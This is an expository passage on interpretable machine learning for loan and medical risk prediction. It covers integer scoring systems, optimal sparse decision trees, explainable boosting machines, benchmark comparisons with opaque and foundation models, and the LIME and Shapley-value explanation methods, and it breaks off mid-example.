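RiskSLIM struggles with many correlated features. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) reports that RiskSLIM failed to finish within 15 minutes on a FICO credit dataset once it was allowed more than one feature. The paper's method runs faster but does not prove that its model is optimal. It first builds a logistic regression with few features and decimal weights, adding one feature at a time and keeping the ten best partial models at each step. It then swaps single features in and out to collect other models that fit almost as well. Finally, it multiplies each model's weights by several different constants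 before rounding them, and keeps the version with the lowest loss.

If the lender multiplies all the applicant's terms by 4 before rounding, her missed payment subtracts 5 points, her debt 4 and her applications 1 from a baseline of 4. The total is −6. Dividing it by 4 gives −1.5, or a probability of 0.18, which is close to the original 0.21, and the reasons are back in their original order. FasterRisk also chooses the order and direction of rounding so that one weight's error can offset another's, which plain rounding doesn't do.

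The result is a pool of scoring systems. Liu and colleagues present two that estimate the risk that a breast lesion is malignant. In both, an irregular shape adds 4 points and a clear margin subtracts 5. One also subtracts 2 points for an oval shape, while the other leaves out oval shape and adds 1 point if the patient is 45 or older. They perform about equally well, so a doctor can pick the one that makes more medical sense, and the reasons given for a patient's prediction will depend on that choice.

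More recent methods change how the search works or what it aims for. Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, build scores by boosting, in which each new rule corrects the errors left by the previous ones. On classification tasks, their scores had 60% fewer rules on average than those from AutoScore, an older method. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, build whole-number scores that maximise net benefit over a range of cut-offs, because they argue that a good fit is not the real goal. Net benefit counts correct detections and subtracts false alarms, weighted by how much harm they do. They tested the method on a large credit-risk dataset, among others. Net benefit seems a sensible aim for a lender, which loses much more on a default than it earns on a good loan.

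### Trees that charge for every leaf

A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no conditions until each case reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. A tree for the lender might first separate applicants with a recent missed payment from those without. It might then refuse those with a missed payment if their debt ratio is above 35%, and the others only if it is above 50%. The explanation is the path to the leaf. The applicant would learn that the lender refused her because she had recently missed a payment and her debt ratio was above 35%, and that her income and credit applications did not affect the decision.

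A path through the tree doesn't assign an amount to each feature, so nobody has to rank features or choose a reference point. But the path can include conditions that made no difference. An applicant with a missed payment and a debt ratio of 55% follows the same path as our applicant, although the tree would have refused him even without the missed payment. To find out which conditions mattered, someone has to check where the other branches lead, which takes a few seconds in a tree with four leaves.

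Since the 1980s, most programs have grown trees greedily. They choose the single best split, then the best split within each half, and so on, before pruning branches that seem not to help. A first split that looks mediocre may allow excellent ones later, and a greedy program will never find out. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, point out that nobody can tell how far such a tree is from the best one. Their method, GOSDT, searches for the tree that minimises

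$$\text{error} + \lambda \times (\text{number of leaves}).$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01 and the error is the share of cases the tree gets wrong, an extra leaf must correct more than 1% of cases to be worth including. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that, on a standard test problem, the greedy program CART produced a tree with 16 leaves and GOSDT produced one with 9.

The penalty also makes the search feasible. Suppose the best tree so far gets 20% of cases wrong with four leaves, for a total of 0.24. Another tree, only partly grown, has six leaves, and the leaves that won't be split further already get 19% of all cases wrong. Even if further splits led to no other mistakes, the total would be at least 0.19 + 0.06 = 0.25, so the program can discard this tree and every tree that could grow from it. Different series of conditions can also select the same set of cases, and GOSDT solves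 each such subproblem only once. When it finishes, it has proved that no tree has a lower total on the training data.

The proof covers only the splits that the program searched. A numerical feature can be split between any two neighbouring values, which makes the search huge, so some methods rule out splits between neighbouring cases with the same outcome. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which this restriction lowered the best possible accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. The proof also doesn't show that the tree's reasons are acceptable, since an optimal tree may well split on a proxy such as postcode.

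In 2021, methods like GOSDT could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Later work is faster but gives up some of the guarantee. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) uses an opaque model's results to guess which parts of the search to skip. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) introduces LicketySPLIT, a greedy method that looks further ahead. It tries each possible split, completes the tree below it greedily, and keeps the split that leads to the best complete tree. It then repeats this within each half.

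### Curves in place of weights

The lender's formula takes off 0.05 for each percentage point of debt, whether the ratio rises from 5% to 6% or from 45% to 46%. This is probably wrong. A GAM replaces each weight with a curve, and often adds a few terms for pairs of features:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

$E[y]$ is the expected outcome (for a loan, the probability of repayment), and $g$ converts it to log-odds. $\beta_0$ is the baseline, $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$, and $f_{ij}$ is a two-way table of values for a pair of features. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairwise tables.

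The explainable boosting machine (EBM), released as free software in *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019), learns its curves from small trees. Training starts with the same prediction for everybody. The program computes the residuals, the gaps between the actual outcomes and the current predictions. It fits a small tree to these residuals using only the first feature, say debt, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the debt curve. Then it updates the residuals and does the same for the next feature, starting again with debt after the last one. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) notes that this can take up to ten thousand rounds.

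The finished model may contain a vast number of trees, but nobody needs to read them. The trees for debt split only on debt, so they add up to one step-shaped curve, which the program stores as a table with a value for each narrow range of debt ratios. The program usually trains several such models on different samples of the data and averages their curves. To score the applicant, it looks up 42% in the debt table, does the same for her other features and adds the values. An employee can then sort the values to show her which features mattered most, as with the scorecard.

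To infer how a change in her debt ratio would affect her score, she needs to see the whole curve, not only her own value on it. Suppose her debt again contributes −0.9, but the curve is flat between 35% and 45% and rises steeply as the ratio falls below 35%. Paying her ratio down from 42% to 37% would not change her score, whereas it would add 0.25 under the scorecard.

An EBM's reference point is slightly different from the ones in the table. As *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) explains, a developer could add any constant to a curve and subtract it from the baseline without changing the predictions. To fix the constant, programs usually shift each curve so that its average over the population is zero. A contribution of −0.9 for debt therefore means 0.9 below the average contribution of debt. That isn't quite the same as comparing her with a person who has average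 debt, because the curve's height at average debt generally differs from its average height over the population.

### Choosing the pairs

A model with a thousand features has almost half a million possible pairs, so EBMs include only the most useful ones. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) introduced a quick test called FAST for ranking them. FAST starts from the residuals left after fitting the single-feature curves. For each pair, it makes one cut in each feature's range, which divides the cases into four groups, such as high or low debt with many or few applications. It uses each group's average residual as the prediction for that group and measures the remaining error. After trying all the possible cuts for each pair, it ranks the pairs by their lowest error.

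This test can pick the wrong pair when features are correlated. If repayment depends on a combination of debt and missed payments, and credit applications correlate with debt, then applications and missed payments may also look like a useful pair. Lou and colleagues expect the false pair to look less useful if the program refits the whole model whenever it adds a pair, but that is too slow for large datasets.

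Another criticism, from Krishnamoorthy (2026) in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, is that FAST may neglect pairs whose features predict nothing individually. His results suggest that the problem is small. On an artificial dataset with two such pairs hidden among 100 features, his method ranked cases correctly 96.0% of the time, an EBM 95.6%, and the opaque models 88% or less.

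Pairs of features complicate the explanation more than the prediction. Suppose an EBM also gives the applicant −1.3, but now her missed payment contributes −0.9, her debt −0.7, and the combination of the two a further −0.5. The main reason then depends on how the lender counts the combination. If it counts as part of her debt, debt comes first with −1.2. If it counts with the missed payment, the missed payment comes first with −1.4. Listing the combination separately is the most honest option, but "the effect of debt" still has no single value, because it depends on whether she has missed a payment. Even the −0.5 is partly a convention, since a developer could add any function of debt to the pair's table and subtract it from the debt curve without changing any prediction. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan, in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, accept that modelling pairs gives up some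 interpretability for accuracy.

### Features that share the credit

Correlated features cause a similar problem even without pairs. Suppose the lender records the debt ratio twice, under different names. A model could put all of the −0.9 on the first column, put all of it on the second or split it between them, and its predictions would be the same. The fitting procedure determines the split because the data can't.

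In an EBM, the outcome depends on the learning rate, which is the fraction of each small tree that the program adds to the curve. At a rate of 1, the first column would account for everything it could in the first round and leave nothing for the second. At a rate of 0.01, which Nori and colleagues recommend, the first column accounts for 1% of the remaining effect, the second accounts for 1% of what is left, and the two continue to alternate. In general, the first column's share is $1/(2-\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, or 50.25% at a rate of 0.01. The applicant would see two contributions of about −0.45 instead of one of −0.9, so her debt would rank further behind her missed payment only because its effect was split between two columns.

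An even split is harmless if someone notices it and adds the two halves back together. A model might instead give one column −2.9 and the other +2.0. These also add up to −0.9, but the applicant would read in her list of reasons that her debt had counted both heavily against her and strongly in her favour. Siems and colleagues found in *Curve Your Enthusiasm* that dependence between features produces contributions that cancel each other out like this. In their experiments, their training penalty reduced the problem with little loss of accuracy.

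Real features are rarely exact copies of one another, but debt ratios, credit applications and missed payments all tend to get worse together, so part of a default prediction could be attributed to any of them. Settings that look purely technical can therefore affect the reasons in an explanation. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, tuned an EBM that predicts income to make its rates of high-income predictions for men and women more similar. Sex fell from the fourth most important feature to the tenth, while the model's accuracy hardly changed. Either version would have produced explanations faithful to its own predictions.

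This limits what the explanations justify, though it doesn't make them wrong as descriptions of the model, and people who know the field may reject them. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) remarks that an accurate, transparent EBM can still give explanations that an expert would not consider justifiable.

### How large can an interpretable model be?

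CHADS₂ fits on an index card, but an EBM can have thousands of table entries. In July 2026, Krishnamoorthy compared several kinds of model on 40 datasets by counting the parts a reviewer would have to inspect. The average EBM had 3,273 table entries. RuleFit, which extracts rules from trees and weights each one, had 131 rules and other terms, and the two versions of Krishnamoorthy's own method had 120 and 122. The compact models were slightly less accurate. Sixteen of the datasets were artificial tests that required unusually detailed tables, but even on the 24 real datasets the average EBM had 2,278 entries.

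The same comparison includes XGBoost, a popular program that adds up the outputs of many trees, each of which may combine several features. Most people consider its models opaque, yet they averaged only 1,708 leaves, about half as many parts as the EBMs had. So the number of parts alone can't determine whether a model is interpretable. Krishnamoorthy warns that the parts are not equivalent. A RuleFit rule typically joins three or four conditions, while an EBM entry is a single value for a narrow range of one or two features.

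How a model's parts combine matters more for explaining a single prediction than how many parts it has. CRAN's *Package {ebm}*, the manual for a version of the software, gives default limits of 1,024 ranges for each feature and 64 for each feature in a pair. An EBM with the applicant's four features could have 1,024 entries for debt, 1,024 for income and 4,096 for the two combined, or over 6,000 in total. Her score would still be the sum of a baseline and five values, which anyone could check in a minute. An XGBoost model would add up one leaf value from each of perhaps hundreds of trees, and her debt might appear in most of those trees alongside other features.

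Lipton distinguishes between simulatable and decomposable models. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, classify decision trees, including GOSDT's, as simulatable, and logistic regression and EBMs as decomposable. No one could keep 3,000 table entries in mind, but each table has its own meaning, and people can view it as a graph. Radenovic and colleagues stress that such graphs describe exactly how the model computes its predictions. A smooth curve with 1,024 entries may be easier to understand than ten rules with four conditions each.

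The number of terms is a more serious limit than the number of entries. Suppose an EBM has 60 terms and the lender tells the applicant her top four reasons. If 40 of the remaining terms take off 0.03 each, they take off 1.2 in total, as much as her missed payment did in the scorecard, but they aren't on the list. Each listed reason is accurate, but she could fix all four and still be refused because of things nobody told her about. This can't happen with the four-feature scorecard, because a list of four reasons covers every feature.

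Large tables are also difficult to audit. The odd drop after age 100 in Wang and colleagues' pneumonia model showed up on a graph because age is an obvious feature to check. A reviewer could easily miss a similar step in the fortieth curve, or in one corner of a table for two features. Radenovic and colleagues trained additive models on newsgroup posts with 146,016 features, one for each word or similar item. These models still have one curve for each feature, but that is too many for anyone to read in practice.

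An EBM with thousands of entries therefore still seems interpretable if it has few enough terms for a person to see every contribution to her score. With dozens of terms, it is interpretable mainly for specialists who have time to study the graphs. Krishnamoorthy suggests that organisations decide in advance how many parts their reviewers can check and limit the model to that number. A lender that did so would know that someone had reviewed every part of the model that could affect a score.

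## How much accuracy does an interpretable model give up?

A lender that commits to a scorecard or an EBM rules out most of the functions that a computer could fit to its records. If one of those functions predicts default better, the lender will approve more loans that fail and refuse more people who would have repaid. Many researchers have assumed that interpretable models lose accuracy in this way. In 2016 DARPA, the American defence research agency, illustrated a call for research with a chart showing a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin points out that the chart had no units on either axis and was not based on data.

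Cynthia Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule. She writes that on properly prepared tables of naturally meaningful features, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex classifiers, such as deep networks and boosted trees, and much simpler ones, such as logistic regression or a short list of rules. She concedes that deep networks have a large advantage on images.

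Her evidence comes from a few projects. COMPAS, which uses 137 questionnaire items, predicts rearrest no better than three if-then rules about age and number of past crimes. In 2018 FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. Interpretable models predicted just as well, and an additive model won one of the prizes. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset.

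COMPAS is a weak comparison, because an opaque model might do much better than a commercial questionnaire. Rudin does cite other studies in which standard and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well. The FICO result is a fairer test and closer to the loan applicant's case, but it covers only one dataset. Rudin, an advocate of interpretable models, also worked on both the grid project and the winning FICO model, so she chose these examples from her own experience. They show that an interpretable model can match an opaque one, but not how often it does.

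### Comparisons on many datasets

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tried many settings for each model and tested them on data held back from training, for a total of 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. A smaller study, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, compared five GAMs with six common models on twelve datasets and also found GAMs competitive.

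A strict trade-off would mean that a more interpretable model is always less accurate. A few datasets on which a GAM is more accurate than a less interpretable model are enough to refute that, but GAMs could still be slightly less accurate on average.

Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods only with one another, so their results show how much the choice of method affects accuracy, but not how much accuracy interpretable models give up compared with opaque ones. They tested nine methods on 137 regression datasets, where the outcome is a number such as a price, and seven methods on 79 classification datasets, where it is a yes or no, such as whether a borrower defaults. They restricted the settings to keep the models readable, for example by limiting decision trees to six questions in a row.

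In regression, the ranking was clear. EBMs came first, closely followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Ordinary linear models were near the bottom. In classification, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly, but the rest were too close to rank. Billa and colleagues then tried to predict which of two methods would do better from properties of the dataset, such as its size and how well a straight line fits it. This worked for regression but hardly at all for classification. A lender therefore can't look up the best interpretable model for predicting default, and has to try several on its own data.

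### Networks that arrive already trained

For years, the leading opaque models for tables were boosted trees such as XGBoost and CatBoost, which are trained from scratch on each new table. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' technical report on its own model of that name, describes how tabular foundation models have overtaken boosted trees on standard benchmarks. A tabular foundation model is a network trained once, on a huge number of tables, that then predicts on a new table without further training.

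The training tables are often artificial. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates them for a model of this kind. The program chooses the numbers of rows and columns and creates a random graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. It computes each variable as a random function of the variables that point to it, then selects some variables as features and one as the outcome. The network receives the outcomes for some rows and predicts the others. The longest stage of training uses 500,000 batches of 64 tables each.

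To use such a network, the lender would give it the records of old loans, with their outcomes, and the applicant's four features. TabPFN-3.5 accepts up to a million rows. Its last step for a yes-or-no outcome is a kind of weighted vote, in which each past borrower's outcome counts for more or less depending on the applicant. Nobody can follow how the network's 220 million adjustable numbers produce those weights, so the vote doesn't amount to an explanation by similar cases. None of the 220 million numbers is a weight on debt, because Prior Labs fixed them all before the lender supplied its data.

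### The TabArena ranking

TabArena is a regularly updated benchmark of prediction methods on 51 real tables, 38 for classification and 13 for regression. Over half of the tables have fewer than 10,000 rows. Each method gets an Elo rating, as in chess, based on how often it beats the others. The benchmark sets the rating of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, at 1,000 points with default settings.

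Cheng and colleagues reproduce the 99-entry ranking as it stood in October 2026. In the table below, a "combined" entry combines several of the models that the benchmark produced by running one method with many settings.

| Method | Elo, all 51 | Elo, classification | Elo, regression | Improvability, all 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5, default settings | 1,859 | 1,845 | 2,144 | 7.6% |
| CatBoost, combined | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,521 | 16.7% |
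| XGBoost, combined | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 | 17.8% |
| EBM, combined | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 20.6% |
| EBM, best single setting | 1,220 | 1,268 | 1,105 | 21.2% |
| Linear model, combined | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 33.8% |

A gap in Elo translates into an expected win rate. If two methods have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, method A should beat method B on a share of datasets equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

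The combined EBM should therefore beat XGBoost on about 35% of datasets, CatBoost on 30% and TabPFN-3.5 on 3%. XGBoost should beat TabPFN-3.5 on 5%, so the largest gap among these models is between the foundation model and the older models, interpretable or opaque. Three other foundation models rank higher than TabPFN-3.5.

Against XGBoost, the EBM's expected win rate is 41% in classification but 16% in regression, though the regression figure is less certain because it comes from only 13 datasets. Predicting default is classification, and Rudin's claim was about classifiers, so the 41% is the fairer test of that claim. Tuning also matters a lot. XGBoost at its default settings is rated 1,209, so a lender that tunes an EBM carefully may well do better than one that uses XGBoost without tuning it.

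The combined EBM is harder to read than the model described earlier. If the program averages the EBMs' log-odds, the combination is still a GAM, because an average of sums of curves is itself a sum of curves. If it averages probabilities instead, the applicant's result is no longer a sum of contributions. The combined models may also use different pairs of features, which adds terms. The more readable version loses little. With the best single setting for each method, the EBM should beat XGBoost on 34% of datasets, almost the same share as before.

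### How much larger are the errors?

A win rate doesn't measure the size of the wins. If XGBoost were very slightly better than an EBM on every dataset, it would have a 100% win rate even though the difference would be too small for anyone using the predictions to notice.

TabArena's other measure, improvability, comes closer to what a lender wants to know. As Prior Labs explains it, improvability measures how much better the predictions would get if, for every dataset, someone replaced the method with whichever one did best there. If a method has error $e$ on a dataset and the best method there has error $e^*$, its improvability is

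$$\frac{e-e^*}{e},$$

and the benchmark averages this over all the datasets. An EBM's 20.6% means that the best method for each dataset would remove about a fifth of its error on average.

If the best method on a dataset had an error of 1.00, the improvability values in the table would correspond to errors of 1.08 for TabPFN-3.5, 1.22 for XGBoost and 1.26 for the EBM. The EBM's error would be about 3.5% higher than XGBoost's and 16% higher than TabPFN-3.5's. This conversion is rough because the published values are averages over very different datasets.

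For a yes-or-no outcome, a common measure is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The error is then one minus the AUC. If the lender's EBM had an AUC of 0.80, gaps of this size would put XGBoost at about 0.81 and TabPFN-3.5 at about 0.83. Many lenders would ignore a gain of about 0.01, but a gain of about 0.03 might be worth having.

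Improvability can also exaggerate small differences. Switching from a model with an AUC of 0.997 to one with 0.998 removes a third of the error, although both are nearly perfect. Prior Labs found that two datasets of this kind, one of them on bankruptcies of Polish companies, accounted for most of the difference in improvability between TabPFN-3.5 and a rival. The measure also depends on which other methods are in the ranking. XGBoost's improvability rose from 17.1% in Prior Labs' table of September 2026 to 17.8% a month later, probably because new entries had lowered the best errors.

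### Later borrowers, new hospitals and larger tables

Standard benchmarks such as TabArena test a model on rows that resemble the ones it learned from. A lender cannot count on that resemblance, because its model learns from past borrowers and predicts whether people will repay in the future, perhaps during a recession. A hospital may also want to use a model that learned from other hospitals' patients.

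BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 datasets, includes temporal datasets, where the test rows come later than the training rows, and grouped datasets, where the test rows come from a group the model has never seen, such as a new hospital. It also has 27 tables with more than 100,000 rows. The foundation models' advantage is smaller on BeyondArena than on TabArena. Based on the ratings that Cheng and colleagues reproduce, XGBoost should beat TabPFN-3.5 on 18% of BeyondArena's datasets, compared with 5% of TabArena's. Prior Labs reports a similar change for a slower, stronger version of its model, which beat the best conventional method in 96% of tests on TabArena and 79% on BeyondArena.

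On the grouped, temporal and large datasets, the best results still come from combinations of ordinary neural networks trained from scratch on each table. Many of the temporal datasets are also large, so it is hard to tell whether size or temporal structure causes the difficulty. On grouped and temporal tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best older methods.

The networks that lead on those datasets are opaque too, so this does little to help a lender that wants an interpretable model. The published BeyondArena rankings omit EBMs but include linear models, whose expected win rate against XGBoost is 24%, compared with 11% on TabArena. Simple models may therefore be at less of a disadvantage on harder data.

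Billa and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about how EBMs perform when conditions change. In regression, they trained each method on three quarters of the range of outcomes and tested it on the remaining quarter. EBMs stayed among the best methods, while decision trees fell in the ranking. An EBM therefore seems a reasonable choice of interpretable model when conditions change, but it is unclear how it would compare with a foundation model on next year's borrowers.

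### When does the gap matter?

A more accurate model is useful only if it improves decisions. The applicant's estimated probability of repayment was 0.21, and the cut-off was 0.5. A better model might have put it at 0.15 or 0.30, but the lender would still have refused her. Most of the benefit comes from better decisions about applicants close to the cut-off.

A lender can estimate that benefit from its own records. Suppose it trains an EBM and an opaque model on loans from earlier years, then tests both on 10,000 loans from the most recent year, with cut-offs set so that each model approves 8,000. The EBM's approvals include 400 loans that defaulted, and the opaque model's include 370. If a default costs $5,000 and a repaid loan earns $500, the lender would have made $1.8 million with the EBM and $165,000 more with the opaque model.

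The lender should also check whether chance could explain the difference. Say the models disagree about 150 of the borrowers who defaulted. The EBM approves 90 whom the opaque model refuses, and the opaque model approves 60 whom the EBM refuses. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the two counts would typically differ by around $\sqrt{150}$, or 12. A difference of 30 is therefore probably real. With a tenth of the data, the counts would be 9 and 6, and chance could easily produce that. A researcher with the smaller sample would report no significant difference even though the opaque model was better, so such a finding means little unless the sample was large enough to detect a difference that matters.

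The lender can then compare the $165,000 with the cost of using the opaque model. With that model, the lender would need a post-hoc method to explain refusals and a way to check those explanations. It might also need a licence, since Prior Labs lets companies test TabPFN-3.5 for free but charges them to use it for commercial decisions. Refused applicants also have an interest in the choice, which the lender's accounts don't include.

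In medicine, thirty fewer mistakes could save thirty lives, so the case for accuracy is much stronger. But the accuracy test has to measure the right thing. More tests on past records would not have exposed the asthma problem in the pneumonia networks, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) reports that during the 2018 California wildfires, Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary opaque model. Rudin cites this as a case in which a model classified highly polluted air as safe to breathe.

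### What defenders of interpretable models reply

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should always aim for an interpretable model that is as accurate as the opaque one, and says that most never try. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) offers a practical method, in which developers start with a linear model or a decision tree, move on to a generalized additive model (GAM), and measure how much accuracy each increase in complexity adds before they adopt an opaque model.

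Rudin goes further and objects to comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset at all. In real projects, people look at a model, notice something odd, correct the data and train again. She says this improved predictions significantly on the New York grid project, whereas changing the algorithm made a difference of at most 1%. The most accurate models her team found were small and had meaningful features. She also gives a theoretical reason to expect this elsewhere. If many different models predict about equally well on the same data, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

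TabArena cannot settle Rudin's claim, because everyone who uses it gets the same finished tables. Its linear models do seem to count against the claim, since they would be expected to beat XGBoost on only about 15% of the classification datasets, and logistic regression was one of her examples. But she was talking about data carefully prepared for the problem, and no one prepared the benchmark's data that way for the linear models. EBMs, which need less preparation, come much closer to XGBoost.

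Her reply is less convincing as a reason to choose the interpretable model as the final one. Correcting the data would presumably help an opaque model too, and she doesn't describe any rival team on the grid project training one on the corrected records. She also wrote before foundation models overtook boosted trees, so although she had never needed an opaque model for a high-stakes decision, her experience doesn't cover the strongest ones now available.

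She does accept that opaque models are useful for finding out how accurate a prediction can be. A lender could use one this way by first correcting its data with the help of an EBM, then running a foundation model on the corrected table. If the foundation model is clearly better, the lender can look at the borrowers for whom the two models' predictions differ. The EBM may lack a term for some pair of features, or it may predict poorly for self-employed people because income means something different for them. Fixing such problems might close the gap, or an interpretable predictor built on top of a foundation model might. If nothing closes it, the lender has to decide whether $165,000 a year is worth giving applicants explanations that someone must check separately.

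## How are the predictions of opaque models explained afterwards?

If the lender uses the opaque model and refuses the applicant, it has no list of each feature's contribution to give her. But it can enter any figures into the model and record the prediction, and most post-hoc methods need little else. They alter the applicant's features, record how the prediction changes, and summarise the results as a set of weights, a rule or a suggested change. Every method also has settings that can change the explanation even when the model and the applicant stay the same.

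### A straight line around one case

LIME shows which features push a prediction up or down among cases similar to the one at hand. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any model. For the applicant, the procedure is:

1. Make up several thousand applicants by randomly altering her features.
2. Run the model on each of them and record the predicted risk.
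3. Give each made-up applicant a weight, which is smaller the more that applicant differs from the real one.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few features to these predictions, so that the most similar cases count most.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model $g$ with the smallest value of

$$\sum_z e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2,$$

where $x$ is the real applicant, $z$ a made-up one, $f$ the opaque model, $D$ the distance between two applicants and $\sigma$ the width of the neighbourhood. The weights in $g$ are the explanation.

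With text, LIME deletes words, and with images it greys out patches. The explanation can therefore refer to words even if the model works on embeddings. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. But a list of patches can't explain a model that classifies photographs as retro because of their sepia tone, since the tone isn't confined to any one patch.

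The explanation depends heavily on the width $\sigma$. Suppose the model gives applicants like ours a risk of 0.50 at any debt ratio of 35% or more, and the risk falls by 0.02 for each percentage point below that. Our applicant's ratio is 42%. If the neighbourhood is so narrow that only ratios between 37% and 47% count, the line is flat and debt gets a weight of zero. If ratios of 22%, 32%, 42%, 52% and 62% count equally, the line rises by about 0.006 per point. The flat line is right for someone who plans to pay off a little debt. The wide version shows that debt matters, but it implies that getting down to 22% would lower her risk by 0.12, when it would lower it by 0.26.

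A lender can measure how well the line fits the made-up cases and report this with the explanation, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggest. They consider LIME fairly robust to the randomness of the sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting the line involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### Dividing a prediction among the features

Unlike LIME's weights, Shapley values always add up to the prediction. They come from game theory. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) introduces them with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work. An employee's Shapley value is a fair share of the profit, based on how much the profit rises when that employee joins each possible group of colleagues. For a prediction, the features take the place of the employees.

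Imagine an opaque model that uses only the applicant's debt ratio (A) and her number of recent credit applications (B). The average predicted risk for all applicants is 0.10. If someone knew only her debt, the expected prediction would be 0.20. If they knew only her credit applications, it would still be 0.10. With both, it is 0.50. The features can become known in two orders:

| Order | Added by debt (A) | Added by applications (B) |
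|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 |
| Applications first | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to 0.40, the difference between her risk of 0.50 and the average of 0.10.

Knowing only her debt adds 0.10 to the prediction, while knowing only her applications changes nothing. Knowing both adds a further 0.30, which the method splits equally between the two features, so her applications get 0.15. It is misleading to read this number as the effect of her applications, because it is the average of the 0.30 they add when her debt is known and the zero they add when it isn't.

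With $M$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $S$ runs over every set of features that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes the same calculation as adding features in a random order and averaging what each one contributes.

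Many people prefer Shapley values because of a uniqueness proof, which Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, summarise. Shapley showed that only this formula satisfies four conditions:

- The values add up to the total, $v(\text{all features})-v(\text{none})$.
- Two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
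- A feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- If $v$ is a weighted sum of simpler functions, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

The proof takes $v$ as given, so it can't settle how to calculate the expected prediction when some features are unknown.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed Shapley values as a common standard for explaining predictions, under the name SHAP. It showed that LIME and five other methods also explain a prediction as a sum of one term per feature. LIME's weighting was chosen by rule of thumb, so its terms may not add up to the prediction, and a feature's term may shrink when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

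The exact formula needs $v$ for every set of features, which means 16 sets for four features but over a million for 20. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP uses a sample of the sets and fits a weighted linear model to them, as LIME does. It gives a set of $k$ known features the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}.$$

With four features, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 0.25 to a set with one or three of the applicant's real values and 0.125 to a set with two. LIME would give little weight to a set with only one, because that case is so unlike her. For tree models such as XGBoost's, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact SHAP values without sampling.

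### What does it mean for a feature to be unknown?

Most models can't make a prediction with part of the input missing, so SHAP has to fill in the unknown features. The simplest way is to take their values from a single reference case. Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary this can be with a linear model that includes gender as an input, using zero as the reference value for every feature. A man's gender contributes nothing if men are coded as 0 but contributes −10 if men are coded as 1, even though the two versions of the model make identical predictions.

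Another option, marginal filling-in, is to fill in the unknown features many times with the values of randomly chosen people and average the predictions. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the resulting Shapley values equal the average of those computed with each of these people as the single reference case. For a linear model, one reference case with average feature values gives the same Shapley values.

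Conditional filling-in draws only on people who match the applicant on the features already known. For example, suppose a model uses debt and ignores credit applications, giving a risk of 0.45 to people with high debt and 0.05 to everyone else. Half of all applicants have high debt and half have made many applications, but 90% of those with many applications have high debt. Our applicant has high debt and has made many applications.

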